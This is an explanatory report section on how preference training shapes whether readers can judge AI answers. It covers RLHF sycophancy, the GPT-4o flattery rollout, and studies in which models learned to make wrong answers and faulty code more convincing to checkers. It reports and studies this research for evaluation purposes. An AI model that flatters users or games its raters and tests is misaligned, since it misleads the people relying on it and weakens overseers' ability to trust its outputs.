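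The layout also needs a test after people have stopped using it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes measuring how well people judge new claims on unfamiliar topics, without the assistant, months after they practised. It cites a study by Rani and colleagues in which an AI improved people's judgments while they had it, but their unaided accuracy fell over four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may explain the fall. *Althea* (2026) has a better design, which compares two kinds of AI help with people's own searches and with no checking task, and tests everyone again about ten days later. The tetanus layout would have failed if people who had used it for a month then judged new health claims without it less accurately than people who had used ranked results, however well they had done with it.

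## How to train models whose answers readers can judge

The layout for the tetanus question needs a model that will write out both recommendations and admit what it couldn't find, which depends largely on how the model was trained. After a language model has learned to write, developers train it further to give replies that suit users, commonly guided by people's preferences.

### What preference training rewards

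In preference training, people called raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual version, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

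The score reflects which answer the rater chose but not why. A rater might choose an answer because its explanation helped her understand a vaccine schedule, or because it sounded certain. Training reinforces whatever the chosen answers have in common, so a model can learn to persuade people as well as inform them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight lean among raters can grow. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. Suppose a user writes that a flu vaccination lasts five years, and the model agrees 30% of the time before preference training. Raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. If all agreeing replies get the same score, and all correcting replies get the same lower score, then

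$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training. With $\beta = 1$, the model agrees 39% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it agrees 76% of the time, although the raters' preference was only 60 to 40. A model that agreed just 1% of the time at the start would reach about 7%, so a model with firm knowledge of the subject has less to lose.

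Shapira and colleagues tested how common such leans are. They took factual questions, added a user's false belief to each, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training therefore pushes models towards flattery often enough to need a remedy, though not always.

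Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the flu example, a penalty of about 0.41 cancels the raters' lean and keeps agreement at 30%. They proved that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. The method also needs software to recognise agreement with a false belief, even when the user only hints at the belief. Strong training may teach the model to get round that software.

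### When users rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy grows faster when the person who asked the question rates the replies, because that person may believe the misconception in the question. They didn't test this, but public voting sites and chatbot thumbs-up buttons both collect ratings this way.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 such votes on answer engines. Visitors to a public website typed a question, read anonymous answers from two of 13 models, and could vote for the one they preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win. When the researchers added features of the answers to the preference formula, the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. This means that an answer whose citation count was one unit higher on their normalised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise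 similar answer. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%.

A language model checked whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. In predicting votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes. If the citations caused the votes, training a model on those votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

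We can't tell from the votes why people preferred an answer, since answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other features they liked. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, irrelevant citations had no clear effect on trust. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, took the top three places. They discarded irrelevant pages and cited fewer sources than comparable models, so voters weren't simply picking the answer with the most links.

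Training a model on user ratings risks making it sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

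The update did well on standard tests, and the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

Training a model to sound friendly can make its answers worse even when the training doesn't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, keeping the content as close as they could, and trained five models on the results. The models' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

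The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the damage. Nearly all the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the change.

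### When raters can't see the evidence

Raters can also reward errors because they have no way to find them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. Readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, which experienced students had ten minutes to check.

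The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from judgments of arguments about stories, and the other from general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because human checkers tended to write simple tests too.

| Training reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
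|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how much more convincing its errors became. After training, the model invented better evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried. People spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

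A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. They inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could hardly be used to judge correctness, so persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward.

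Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general votes with the full story and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little. They didn't repeat the tests with human readers or retrain the other two models, so they haven't shown that training leaves readers' judgment unharmed. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products that used feedback from users.

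The original experiment is therefore better evidence about raters who can't check answers than about preference training in general. A rater who votes on an answer about vaccines without opening its links is much like a reward model that isn't given the story. Developers can reduce the risk by showing raters the evidence, giving them time to read it, and using raters who didn't write the question.

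### Training models to quote or abstain

OpenAI and DeepMind tried to give raters that evidence before ChatGPT existed. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web in a text-only browser, follow links, save quotations and then write an answer with references. Raters compared pairs of answers along with their references, and preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. The researchers warned that a capable model could learn to choose sources that raters find convincing and leave out opposing evidence.

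*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. On a set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of its answers to be both plausible and backed by the quotation. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, 90% of the remaining answers met both criteria.

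Out of a hundred questions, that policy replaced 80 good answers and 20 bad ones with about 60 good ones, 7 bad ones and 33 refusals. It prevented about 13 bad answers but lost about 20 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a good answer does good. That is easily true for drug doses but probably not for film trivia.

A genuine quotation, like a link, can accompany a false answer and seem to support it. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

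Today's answer engines do much of what these two systems did, and they search far more flexibly. Many run several rounds of searches, and reasoning models compare the pages and drop weak ones before writing. But they usually paraphrase a page and link to it, whereas GopherCite showed the reader the quotation. A developer could restore that benefit by rewarding a model only when a separate checker finds the claim in the cited passage, and by having raters read that passage before they vote.

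### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Another approach is to reward a model for what readers come to believe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs from which readers could make well-calibrated forecasts. A reader sees the paragraph and then a related question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is

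$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the paragraph, $y$ is the true answer, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to $y$. The reward is 0 if the reader is certain of the truth and falls steeply as the reader becomes confident of something false.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's best guess is right 70% of the time on questions like it. The model can state its guess flatly, give it 70% confidence, or sit on the fence:

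| Probability the reader gives to the model's guess | Reward if the guess is right | Reward if it is wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest statement earns the highest average reward. A rater who chose the more impressive paragraph might well have preferred the unhedged one. The model also can't do well by always hedging. If it learns enough to be right 95% of the time and says so, its average reward rises to −0.20.

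Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They had it write many paragraphs on the same subject, and a larger model summarised them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs gave the same answer to a trivia question, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. They trained the small model on these summaries and then applied the reward. At this stage, software that imitated a reader made the forecasts, because human readers would have been too slow and expensive.

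When human readers later used the paragraphs to answer trivia questions, their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of people who read text from a model trained only to be factually correct, and much better calibrated. Simulated readers showed similar gains on science questions. The model that wrote the paragraphs also gave useful confidence levels in biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

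Good calibration across many claims doesn't make each hedge useful. The model was unsure whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. He is South African, so a reader who took the hedge seriously would still have ruled out the right answer.

The researchers also told readers to ignore anything they already knew. This is a sensible way to test whether the text conveys the right confidence, but it measures how well people defer to the model, and epistemic independence requires more than deferring well. A developer could let readers use their own knowledge and open the cited passages before they forecast. Training would then reward text that helps people find the right answer even when the model's own guess is wrong. This would cost more, and it works only for questions with known answers.

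### Training for a range of answers

Preference training can also narrow the range of views in a model's answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers that favour voter identification and 40% prefer answers that oppose it. If the model initially argued each side half the time, training with $\beta = 5$ would make it argue in favour 88% of the time.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues described three ways for a model to preserve a range of views. An *Overton pluralistic* model includes all the reasonable answers in one reply. A *steerable* model answers from a particular perspective on request. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population would. Sorensen and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training and found signs that the training made the models' answers less like the spread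 of human opinion.

Each aim can conflict with accuracy. If 20% of people believe that a flu vaccination lasts five years, a model that reproduces public opinion will repeat the mistake in about a fifth of its answers. A steerable model can give an anti-vaccine campaigner more reasons for what he already thinks. For a model to list every reasonable answer, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. If raters reward the model for sounding balanced, it may learn to present a fringe claim beside a well-established one.

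Developers can limit the conflict by rewarding different things for different questions. When a question has a known correct answer, they can reward accuracy and well-judged confidence. For the tetanus question, raters could check that the reply includes both countries' recommendations and attributes each to the right authority. For voter identification, developers could ask people on each side whether the reply states their position fairly, and have someone else check the facts. A single vote for the better answer would combine all of these judgments.

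Training a model to give a wider range of claims won't make up for a narrow set of retrieved pages, since retrieval and model size both affect how varied the claims are.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The section "Seek the truth together" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity who helps people make their own decisions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and gives this as a reason for models to follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of their own view of what is good for society.

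The same chain lets developers and users override many of the defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay. Allowing this respects the user's freedom but won't necessarily help them judge the subject.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models. It accepts that people may depend on an AI for things they can't check, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to the view of independence that follows from Hardwig and Goldman. The document asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, but to speak plainly where the evidence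 is clear.

Publishing a norm doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. According to *Claude's Constitution*, a third-party commentary with the same title as the constitution itself, Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which it describes as a way to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution.

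Such tests can catch a model that flatters users or hides its uncertainty. But a reply could meet every rule about honesty and balance and still be so long that people read only the first line, so developers have to run tests with people to find out whether they can judge the model's answers.

### A check before and after training

The developer should randomly assign readers to the model as it was before training or to a trained version, without telling them which, and let them open links as they would at home. The results should again separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a company compares two ways of training its model on yes-or-no questions:

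| | Before training | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are right | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Readers correct when the model is right | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Readers correct when the model is wrong | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Readers correct overall | 82.5% | 86% | 86% |
| Readers' average rating, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Version A would get higher ratings, and overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two. But version A's readers catch only a fifth of its errors, half as many as before training, while version B's readers catch more than half. If a group decides by majority vote, that difference could determine whether it corrects a shared mistake. Version B's readers also reject more right answers, so a company that answers mostly trivial questions might still reasonably choose version A.

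Training also changes which questions a model gets wrong. If it removes the obvious errors, readers will catch a smaller share of those that remain, even if the model is no more persuasive. The developer should therefore also compare the versions on questions that both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. If each person judges one wrong answer, the test needs about 170 people per group to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of wrong answers that readers accept. These responses should stay out of the training data, because a model trained on them could learn to pass the test by exploiting those readers' habits.
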